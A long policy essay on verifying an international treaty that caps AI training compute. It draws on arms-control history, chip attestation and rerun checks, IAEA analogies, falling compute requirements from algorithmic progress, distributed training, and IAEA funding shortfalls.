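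Governments were turning inspectors away long before AI. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that agreements to limit arms are rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see things that would help their own side in a war. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain the rarity, because two rivals would both save money by arming less, and each could prove its compliance by letting the other inspect. An agreement has to give inspectors enough access to catch cheating without making the host easier to attack, and sometimes no level of access does both.

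They express this in a model in which one state may arm secretly while the other watches. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, the first state will keep an agreement that has no inspections if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, compared with getting caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

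Suppose λ is 10% and k is negligible. The rival needs only an 11% chance of detecting the effort if G is twice S, but a 44% chance if G is five times S. If G is more than ten times S, even certain detection is not enough, because the one-in-ten chance of succeeding first is worth the risk. A government that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance would put G very high.

Inspections make it easier to see whether a country is complying, but they can also help the inspecting side in a conflict. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had already placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect the regime, although it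 no longer had weapons programmes to hide. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

A state may also want to hide its weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because inspectors would have seen how few military supplies it had. The era's naval treaties avoided the problem by limiting large warships, which spies could see in the shipyards. That approach would be less useful for AI, because large data centers already exist for legal purposes, and spies can't tell from outside whether one is violating the treaty.

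The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes agree on inspections that protect secrets. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor at the exit that would show whether a missile was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Both governments accepted the risk that some violations might escape notice.

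Panda and McKeon regard politics as the main obstacle to verification. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents have so much influence because governments won't accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy those opponents. If so, an inspection method that protected secrets better would also reduce political opposition.

### Reactors, silos, laboratories and data centers

Inspection is riskier for the host with some technologies than with others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the difference with two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when uses are hard to distinguish, and a close look reveals more about unrelated activities when the technology is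 highly integrated.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Experience with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | High | Low | Satellites were enough for the first agreements |
| Nuclear reactors and fuel plants | Low | Low | States accept intrusive inspection |
| Biological laboratories | Low | High in civilian industry | The treaty banning biological weapons has no standing inspection system |
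| AI clusters | High for the building, low for the work inside | High | None under a treaty |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies. States almost never reached an agreement on those that, like drones and cyber weapons, were widely used across the armed forces and the civilian economy and had military uses that were hard to tell from civilian ones. This group had only five cases, so the pattern is only suggestive. It helps explain why the IAEA's access to reactors is a poor guide to what governments would allow in data centers. An inspector at a reactor learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces or economy.

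Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argues in his War on the Rocks essay *Proving the Negative* that AI clusters fall between missile silos and biology labs in how hard they are to inspect. A cluster is a large industrial installation, but it may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the military as well as researchers. An inspector who checked the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can bring its computers into use and where its bottlenecks are.

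A compute threshold applies whatever the purpose of a training run, so inspectors have less need to distinguish military from civilian uses, but it does nothing about the integration of the two. Governments could reduce that integration by keeping large training runs and intelligence work in separate buildings. Long-range rockets became easier to control after a similar separation. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet space programme and military used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in silos and space rockets looked different from them, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. But AI companies now train models and serve customers on the same chips, so separating the two would cost them money.

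### Checking a run by repeating part of it

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs that later researchers have built on. It extends an earlier method called proof-of-learning, which lets a developer prove how it trained a model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the main parts, which fit together roughly as follows:

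1. Software built into each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model's parameters and computes a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. Nobody can reconstruct the parameters from the hash, but the owner can't later claim that the chip held a different model.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the code and copies of the model at successive stages.
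3. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the developer which recorded run produced each hash. A hash that fits no record points to undeclared work.
4. A neutral cluster that both sides trust repeats a short stretch of the training, from one saved copy of the model to the next. If the result matches the later copy, the record is probably genuine.

The developer's secrets go no further than the neutral cluster, and inspectors only need to learn whether the results match.

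Random checks would work about as well here as in the search for dummy chips. On the slower assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 0.33% of what 100,000 H100s can do in 100 days. Inspectors who checked 700 chip-days at random would again have about a 90% chance of picking at least one from the forbidden run, whether it was spread over many chips or concentrated on a few. The reruns would take more than 700 chip-days of computing, because each chip in a large run does only part of the calculation and depends on results from the others.

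All of this assumes that the chips report accurately and that developers cannot invent a convincing record. Shavit acknowledged that researchers still had to develop an efficient and provably secure version. An alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but Shavit judged it too slow for training runs of this size.

### Six independent checks

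*Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes the rerun method in a system of six checks, called layers. The layers would work largely independently, so a violator who defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Gives the most detailed view | Buyers may not trust the manufacturer, and insecure chips may need replacing |
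| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure signs of activity such as power use, while trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | Can work with existing chips | Researchers have not solved all the technical problems |
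| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Needs no new technology | Fails if the few people who know are loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Has precedents | Fails if staff can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Needs no permission | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

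If six independent layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it more than 98% of the time. The three layers that rely on people would together have an 87.5% chance. These figures would be lower in practice, because a government that could frighten its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

The analog sensors address a gap in the rerun method. A developer might describe every declared run truthfully but use some of its chips for an undeclared one. Inspectors would therefore estimate the data center's total computing from measurements such as its power use, and check that the declared work added up to the same amount. This resembles the material balance at a plutonium plant, where measurement error can also hide a diversion. A 1% error in the estimate for 100,000 H100s over 100 days would equal 100,000 chip-days, enough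 for three runs of 10^24 FLOP.

Smaller data centers would leave less room for such errors, but the study covers only rules on using thousands of chips for several months. MIRI's draft is meant to control much smaller runs, so its inspectors could not assume that methods designed for thousands of chips would work for a few hundred.

### What works today

A chip that can prove what it has been doing would help with several of these checks. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the parts needed, which the company included to protect customers who share computers in the cloud. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature. It can then produce a signed report of its state for an outside computer to verify, a process called attestation.

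A treaty would need attestation to cover a whole training run. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that the existing system did not yet support work spread across several chips, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. The existing system also offers little protection against an owner who physically tampers with the chip, which a government trying to evade a treaty could do.

Ansari rated 20 proposed mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI hardware. The ratings depend partly on who might cheat, and several mechanisms have more than one rating.

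| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspection, cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of power use |
| Near-term | Software that checks a chip's location, chip registries |
| Needs research and development | Shavit's method, counting operations on the chip, attestation that can withstand a hostile state |
| Speculative | Cryptographic locks that several governments must open before a run can start |

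Software can already distinguish training from other work by patterns such as power use and network traffic. In one test it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. If it wrongly flagged 5% of permitted jobs, 10,000 of them would produce about 500 false alarms, and inspectors would need more information about each one.

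Ansari finds that the tools a treaty most needs are the least developed. Chip companies might take 18 months to four years to develop chips that count their own operations, and getting enough of them into use could take another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they say they think states could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under one of their schemes, states would add special-purpose verification hardware to data centers and build a separate one, checked by both sides, to analyse sensitive information privately. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of equipment, since governments could install external devices without waiting for a new generation of chips. The system is not ready yet, and Harack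 and colleagues expect it to need major investment.

Ansari argues that the hardware, like an IAEA seal, could be useful without being tamper-proof if tampering left evidence. A state with an advanced laboratory might break into individual chips, but doing so thousands of times would be extremely expensive. A hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacturing is a more serious danger because it could affect every chip. China would have reason to worry about this if the verification system relied on an American company's chips.

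Physical inspection would avoid that dependence, and Ansari rates it as usable now. But inspectors cannot tell from a visit alone what the chips are calculating. The most demanding inspections, with short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

### Borrowing the IAEA's tools

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate countries. She considered how each could apply to AI models and to computing hardware, and whether it was feasible technically, institutionally, politically and in the near future. She discusses three in detail:

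- **High feasibility:** a public database of news, research papers, company announcements and shipping information. The IAEA has a similar internal system that collects new material twice a day, which analysts then check by hand.
- **Medium feasibility:** voluntary reports in which AI companies disclose more than the law requires, such as summaries of their computing use. Companies already publish some information about the abilities and risks of new models.
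- **Low feasibility:** a compulsory, confidential list of all the hardware in each data center, modelled on the inventories that nuclear plants submit.

Krawec's ratings mainly reflect whose consent each tool requires. A few researchers could start the database without asking anyone, but it would not show what was running inside a data center. A hardware list is technically simple, but Krawec gives it a low rating because no international body has the power to demand one. An AI treaty could create such a body, so her ratings are more useful for deciding what to do before a treaty than for judging what would work under one.

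The IAEA also provides neutral inspectors. In principle, an independent body could see everything and tell the other countries only whether the host had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off if both sides trusted the body. Iraq's experience with the CIA shows how difficult it can be to establish that trust.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) compares inspection systems using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties used their own inspectors 95% of the time. Institutional inspectors appeared in about 47% of the multilateral cases, and they relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors did. An AI treaty that began with the United States and China might therefore start with national inspectors and need an independent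 organisation as more countries joined.

Such an organisation would struggle to recruit people who understood the newest training methods. Inspectors at the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### When better analysis reveals too much

Daley argues that inspectors could learn secrets even if they received only a short message each day confirming that a data center had done no forbidden training. The timing of the messages might show how often a laboratory ran experiments. An analyst could combine them with satellite images, hiring records and chip deliveries to work out when a new model was due. A country would also have to consider what its rival might learn in ten years by applying better AI to stored records.

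Daley therefore expects better monitoring to create new resistance. A government that fears what others might infer from its data will provide less of it. Its rival, now less certain that the government is complying, will ask for more access, which increases the government's fear. Better analysis could make it harder for the two sides to agree, even though their instruments can detect more.

The missile sensor used under the INF Treaty shows that better technology can also make agreement easier. But inspectors used it to answer one narrow question about an object leaving a factory. Records from a data center would accumulate for years and could be combined with many other sources. Daley's argument is stronger for continuous monitoring, which MIRI's draft requires, than for a single measurement.

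Daley proposes a design requirement he calls filterability. The system itself should separate evidence of compliance from other information, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they don't need. The host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Designers would test how much someone could learn by asking repeated questions or combining the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he thinks no one has proven that an entire system could withstand a hostile state. Filterability also couldn't stop intelligence agencies from using other sources.

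### Two lessons from nuclear testing

Some uncertainty would remain, and rivals may disagree about how much they can accept, as Moscow and Washington did in the 1963 test-ban talks. The inspections they argued over would have reduced the uncertainty but also given each side opportunities to spy.

Opponents of a test ban could also point out that an explosion in a large underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. How easily a country could hide a test this way depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and engineering. Opponents chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters emphasised the difficulties and the consequences of getting caught. Daley expects the same arguments over how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect.

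American and Soviet scientists had more success with the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it, and they disagreed about how to measure an explosion's size. Each country set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site, the Americans in Nevada and the Soviets in Kazakhstan, while the other country's scientists measured it there. The two governments agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

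The United States and China could try something similar by each running a declared training job and letting the other estimate its size. This would be easier than inspecting an intelligence data center, because the host could choose a harmless job and remove any secrets beforehand. The test would show whether the instruments worked, but not whether either government would allow them into its most sensitive sites.

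Daley also wants countries to test methods together before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing ideas that became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI is changing too quickly for such a slow process and proposes short rounds of testing that could start unofficially.

### Warning instead of a limit

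Because a cap would be so difficult to verify, Daley considers a weaker agreement. The United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and allow some monitoring, but neither would have to stop training. The aim would be to avoid surprise, since a country that knew what its rival was training would have less reason to start a costly emergency programme out of fear.

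Even under this agreement, inspectors would have to detect undeclared runs, so the conflict between access and secrecy would remain. The main benefit would be that the countries give up less by complying, because both could continue developing AI. Daley thinks they might accept such an agreement if neither expected a small lead to last. If one country thought getting ahead would give it a permanent advantage, it would not want to warn the other.

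A warning agreement would also leave both countries free to build superintelligence, which supporters of an AI training treaty want to prevent. It could give governments time to object to a dangerous run, but only if they learned of the run before training finished and someone copied the model.

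## Does the amount of computing that must be controlled stay fixed?

A treaty that caps large training runs, or only requires warning of them, needs a size threshold. For nuclear weapons, physics largely sets the threshold, because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A skilled designer may need less than the IAEA's thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235, but no design works with a few grams. The compute needed for a given AI capability, by contrast, falls every year as developers find better methods, so a cap that rules out dangerous systems when governments sign a treaty may allow them a few years later.

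### Why the same ability takes less compute

Researchers call this fall algorithmic progress, although better data also contributes to it. They usually express it as a yearly factor. At 3× a year, a developer needs a third of the training compute that the same level of ability took a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as its GPT-3 of 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

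Some of the gain comes from new designs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2. That one invention was equivalent to about two years of progress at the average rate.

Developers have also learned to choose their training data more carefully and have existing models write some of it. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took about 3% of the compute.

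### How fast the requirement falls

Published estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Yearly fall in compute | What it measures | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 1.5× to 64× |
| 6× | All-round ability of the best models, scored on 38 benchmarks | 1× to 50× |
| 16× to 60× | Catching up with an ability that another model already has, 2023–2025 | 2× to 200×, around a best guess of 20× |

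The 3× figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, and most discussions of AI treaties use it. It leaves out post-training, which has since become much more important, and assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any given date. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has criticized this assumption because it could make the estimate far too high or too low.

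Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, obtained the 6× figure by combining 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single ability score, C. They assume that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in size. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result is very sensitive to k. With the Llama 2 family alone it is 4×, and with Llama 3.1 it is 20×.

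The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score on a widely used index of AI ability, it traces the smallest training run that had reached that score at each date. A weighted average across the scores gives a fall of about 60× a year, and the median gives 16×. Individual scores gave anything from 2× to 30,000×, which one critic took as proof that the method was unreliable. The critic added that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on such tests. But when asked in the discussion under the paper to forecast the following year, the same critic predicted a fall of about 13×, so the two sides disagreed more about the method than about what would happen.

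The catch-up rate is the right one for judging how soon a small group could reproduce an existing model. It is probably too high for superintelligence. Nobody has built one yet, so a developer could not distil it from a larger model or copy a recipe that had already worked. The 3× and 6× estimates are a better guide for superintelligence, though neither is precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6×, while Epoch AI's newsletter gives a guess of 10× including post-training, with an 80% chance of between 2× and 50×.

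### What this does to a cap

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is about what 10,000 H100s can do in 100 days. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid the run, because its ceiling is 10^24 FLOP. The capability will come within the ceiling once the compute it needs has fallen by a factor of 30. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, that takes

ln(30) ÷ ln(g) years

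The last column of the table gives the same calculation for a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today, a thousand times the ceiling. The 1.5× row is an illustration, rather than an estimate, of what would happen if a treaty greatly slowed research.

| Yearly fall in compute | Years until 3 × 10^25 becomes 10^24 | Years until 10^27 becomes 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 8.4 | 17.0 |
| 3× | 3.1 | 6.3 |
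| 6× | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 16× | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 60× | 0.8 | 1.7 |

After 3.1 years at 3× a year, or 1.9 years at 6×, about 330 H100s could do the work of the original 10,000. Satellites could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but almost certainly not one with 330. Better chips would shrink the building further, since each new generation does more calculations for the same space and power.

If the trend continued, a single H100 could do the work of the original 10,000 after 8.4 years at 3× a year, or 5.1 years at 6×. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft treaty, so this is a supporter's account of how the treaty could fail. Nobody knows whether the trend can continue that far. Researchers have measured it mostly on large models, and some improvements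 help small training runs much less.

### Could a treaty slow the fall?

Limiting the size of training runs might itself slow algorithmic progress, because some improvements seem to work better in larger runs. In one set of experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that if algorithms became 10 times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs do not look that different. The effect of scale may be part of the explanation.

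These experiments come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such improvements: the transformer, and the discovery that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data. If this is right, much of the progress came not from a steady flow of new ideas but from two ideas whose benefit grew as companies built larger models, and a cap would stop that growth. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the study extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

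A cap would also make new ideas harder to test. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a University of Chicago team for Epoch AI, found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and confirm the biggest past advances. Ideas that look good in small trials often fail in large ones, and under a treaty researchers could not lawfully find out which ones worked at the largest scale.

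Improvements in training data are harder to restrain with a research ban. In the year before Epoch AI's newsletter post, models improved without much growth in training compute, and better data is the more likely reason, according to the post. MIRI's draft would let companies keep running their existing models, which could write and filter training data for new ones. A research ban would have to cover this use of models too, or the compute needed for a given ability would keep falling.

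A research ban and a compute cap would support each other. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that limiting research without limiting compute would probably be ineffective, because larger training runs would keep getting more out of known methods. MIRI's draft limits both. Koopmanschap and Barten did not study how much a research ban would slow the fall in the amount of computing that must be controlled, and they list the question as future work.

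### Can anyone enforce a ban on research?

A small research group could work on better training methods without using enough chips to attract inspectors' attention. One H100 could run the largest experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* in under an hour, and MIRI's draft does not require anyone to report runs below 10^22 FLOP.

Enforcement would depend mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, focused on the fairly small number of people with the necessary skills. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit many of the best researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Inspectors at approved training runs could also look for unfamiliar methods that work unusually well, since someone probably did forbidden research to find them.

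These checks would work better against companies that want to publish, hire and sell openly than against a government. Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a state unwilling to open its military data centers would probably not open its classified laboratories either. Even a state with no secret programme would have trouble proving it.

A research ban also has to prevent rare breakthroughs, not just slow average progress. Inspectors can't take back a better method once someone publishes it, and Scher and colleagues worry that another invention like the transformer could remove two years of safety margin with little warning.

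As Scher warns, tracking researchers will not be enough once AI systems do most of the research, and Barnett notes that AI companies are racing to automate it. Inspectors would then have to find out what millions of running copies of a model were working on, which is much more intrusive than checking whether a data center is training a new model.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer can split a training run among several smaller sites, although this does not reduce the total compute. Splitting a run this way used to be impractical because chips training the same model had to exchange enormous amounts of data almost constantly. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer between exchanges, sometimes over ordinary internet connections.

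*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on computers around the world in a run that anyone could join. It is the largest of the published examples the paper compares. In mid-2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* found that models trained this way did worse on tests than centrally trained models of similar size. *Covenant-72B* reports that its model is broadly competitive with centrally trained models of its size, but it compares against older ones, including Meta's LLaMA models.

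These runs are still far smaller than the largest conventional ones. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. INTELLECT-1, an earlier distributed model with 10 billion parameters, was trained on a trillion tokens, which implies about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If Covenant-72B used the same amount of data, it needed about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under half of MIRI's ceiling. DeepSeek-V3 used about seven times that estimate. A reader commenting on MIRI's catch-up analysis estimated that GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from early 2025, used perhaps 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be about 500 times as much as Covenant-72B.

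Distributed training therefore does little yet to help build a model beyond the present frontier, but it could already matter under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Completing a run of that size in 100 days takes 120 to 330 H100s. If slow connections did not reduce efficiency, 8 to 21 clusters of 16 chips would be enough, and the draft allows clusters of 16 chips outside monitored facilities. Under the draft, they would still count as one covered cluster because they were working on a shared task, but it would be difficult to detect that they were working together.

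Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, making the permitted clusters smaller, or asking internet companies to look for suspicious traffic. He concedes that a competent adversary might defeat the traffic checks. Making the permitted clusters smaller would also bring more ordinary users under inspection. Enforcement gets easier if dangerous runs are much larger than the ceiling. Performing 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take roughly 225 to 625 permitted clusters, so more people would have to keep the secret and more chips would have to stay off the register.

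### Gains after pre-training

A model can become more capable after the most compute-intensive part of its training. Epoch AI's newsletter cites estimates that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. On two tests of science and mathematics, early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved about as much as they would have with 10 times the training compute. MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower limit on post-training compute because of gains like these.

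Reasoning models also do better when they run for longer, which a limit on training does not prevent. Barnett thinks this may force governments to monitor inference as well. If dangerous results required a lot of inference compute, they would be possible only in large data centers, where inspectors would already be present. But the cost of running models is falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by 5 to 10 times a year for frontier models. Its estimate for better algorithms alone, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, was about 3× a year, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes. A use of AI that needs a monitored data center today might not need one in a few years.

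### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Limiting chips therefore works much better before training than after publication.

When a government dilutes highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel, inspectors can measure the result. But proving that every copy of an AI model has been deleted is, according to Barnett, an unsolved problem. Even if the developer never published the model, ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves others along the way.

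A treaty therefore cannot make the AI available to everyone worse than the best model published before the treaty began. People can also train that model further or distil smaller models from it. Companies keep publishing better models, so the longer governments wait to act, the better that model will be.

How much this matters depends on what those models can do. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing systems because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. A published model that could do advanced AI research on its own would be a far more serious problem, since it could help people get around both the training limit and the research ban.

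### Centrifuges also made bomb programmes smaller

The nuclear threshold has changed in some ways. The first large American enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was about 800 metres long. Centrifuges do the same job in much smaller buildings with roughly a fiftieth of the electricity. They made it possible for a state like Iran to build an enrichment plant without telling the IAEA.

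This weakens the contrast between uranium and compute, especially for undeclared sites. Inspectors searching for a secret programme are usually looking for an enrichment plant or a data centre, and better technology has made both smaller.

But centrifuges did not change how much enriched uranium a bomb needs. An inspector at a declared plant still has to account for 25 kg of uranium-235, and a store of material that was too small for a weapon in 1970 is still too small. Algorithmic progress, however, reduces the compute needed to train a dangerous model. A collection of chips that could not train one when a treaty began might be able to do so later, even if nobody had added any chips.

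The change in nuclear technology was also much slower. Centrifuges came into commercial use about thirty years after the first diffusion plants. A fiftyfold saving over thirty years is about 14% a year, whereas at 3× a year AI developers achieve the same saving in about three and a half years. The IAEA had decades to adapt, yet it gained the right to routine information about the manufacture of centrifuge parts only with the Additional Protocol of 1997. An AI inspectorate would have to make comparable changes every few years.

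### Can governments keep lowering the cap?

A treaty can lower its limits as methods improve, and MIRI's draft allows this. The draft also starts with a margin. If the danger begins at 10^27 FLOP, a ceiling of 10^24 could stay unchanged for about six years with methods improving 3× a year, or about four years at 6×. But nobody knows where the danger begins, so governments would not know when the margin had run out.

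As well as lowering the ceiling, a treaty would have to reduce the size of the clusters that go unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that this size would have to shrink by 3× a year to keep the same protection. Their limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one chip after three. At 6× a year, it would fall below one chip within two years. If the 10^22 FLOP reporting limit fell by a factor of 30, developers would have to report anything that takes more computing than one H100 can do in 11 days.

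At that point the treaty would affect universities, hospitals and small firms that have no interest in superintelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, about as much as 100 H100s. Most of these were not AI sites, but inspectors would need some way to rule them out. The IAEA, by comparison, monitors about 700 declared facilities.

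The cluster limit would next reach ordinary computers. If it fell threefold each year, after four years it would be about a fifth of an H100, roughly the speed of the best gaming graphics cards sold in 2025. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it would be wrong to try.

A lower cap would also do nothing about chips that inspectors had missed. A few hundred hidden H100s might be harmless when a treaty takes effect, but if training methods become 30 times as efficient, those chips would be as useful as 10,000 were at the start.

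## Has nuclear nonproliferation been pursued with full effort?

An AI training treaty will take sustained effort if governments must keep lowering a compute cap and searching for chips they missed. The first person to reply to DAL thought the world could do more than it had done to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because it had never tried very hard. That claim is too vague to test, so it helps to divide effort into four things: the money governments spend, the legal duties they impose, the access they give inspectors, and their willingness to punish violators when doing so harms their other interests.

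### Money

The IAEA plans to spend €171.4 million a year on nuclear verification in 2026 and 2027, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). That is 39% of its operating budget, or about €245,000 for each of the 700 or so facilities it monitors. Some governments also make voluntary contributions.

The nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on their nuclear weapons in 2025, including $69.2 billion by the United States, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ExchangeMonitor, *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025*, 2026). That total was 19% higher than the year before (Le Poidevin, *US leads record rise in spending on nuclear arsenals, campaign group says*, 2026). It was also about 600 times the IAEA's verification budget, which is about $197 million at $1.15 to the euro.

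The comparison is a little unfair because American nuclear weapons also protect allies that might otherwise build their own, and governments fund intelligence, export controls and diplomacy from their national budgets. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American arsenal, had about $2.6 billion for nonproliferation work in 2024. That is 13 times the IAEA's verification budget, but only about 4% of what the United States spent on nuclear weapons the following year.

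A better test is whether governments pay what the inspectors ask for. The IAEA proposed a 2026–2027 budget that would keep up with inflation, but its members froze the budget, leaving it €51 million below the proposal over the two years. The G-77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, described the 2027 freeze as another 3.8% reduction. If prices rise 3.8% a year, the same money will buy about 7% less in 2027 than in 2025, while the agency has a record amount of nuclear material to check.

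John Carlson and John Tilemann, two former Australian officials, trace this policy to the 1980s in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. The main Western contributors began to insist then that budgets throughout the United Nations system grow no faster than inflation, regardless of what each body did. Later they insisted that budgets not grow at all. They paid separately for the programmes they cared about, which gave them more influence over what the agency did.

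Many governments do not pay even the frozen amount on time. The United States and China are together responsible for 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 the agency's director general warned that it had enough money to operate only until mid-August. More than half the members had not yet paid for the year, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). A month earlier, the EU had put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the dues for 2025. A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind.

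In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) reported that two leading nonproliferation agencies faced limits on American funding, although the State Department had said that the agencies directly advanced national security. The claim of low effort is therefore right about funding. The sums are small enough that the countries withholding them could easily pay.

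### What inspectors may demand

States are free to refuse the Additional Protocol. At the end of 2024, 27 years after the IAEA's board adopted it, 73% of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had accepted both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Brazil, which enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, had not accepted the protocol.

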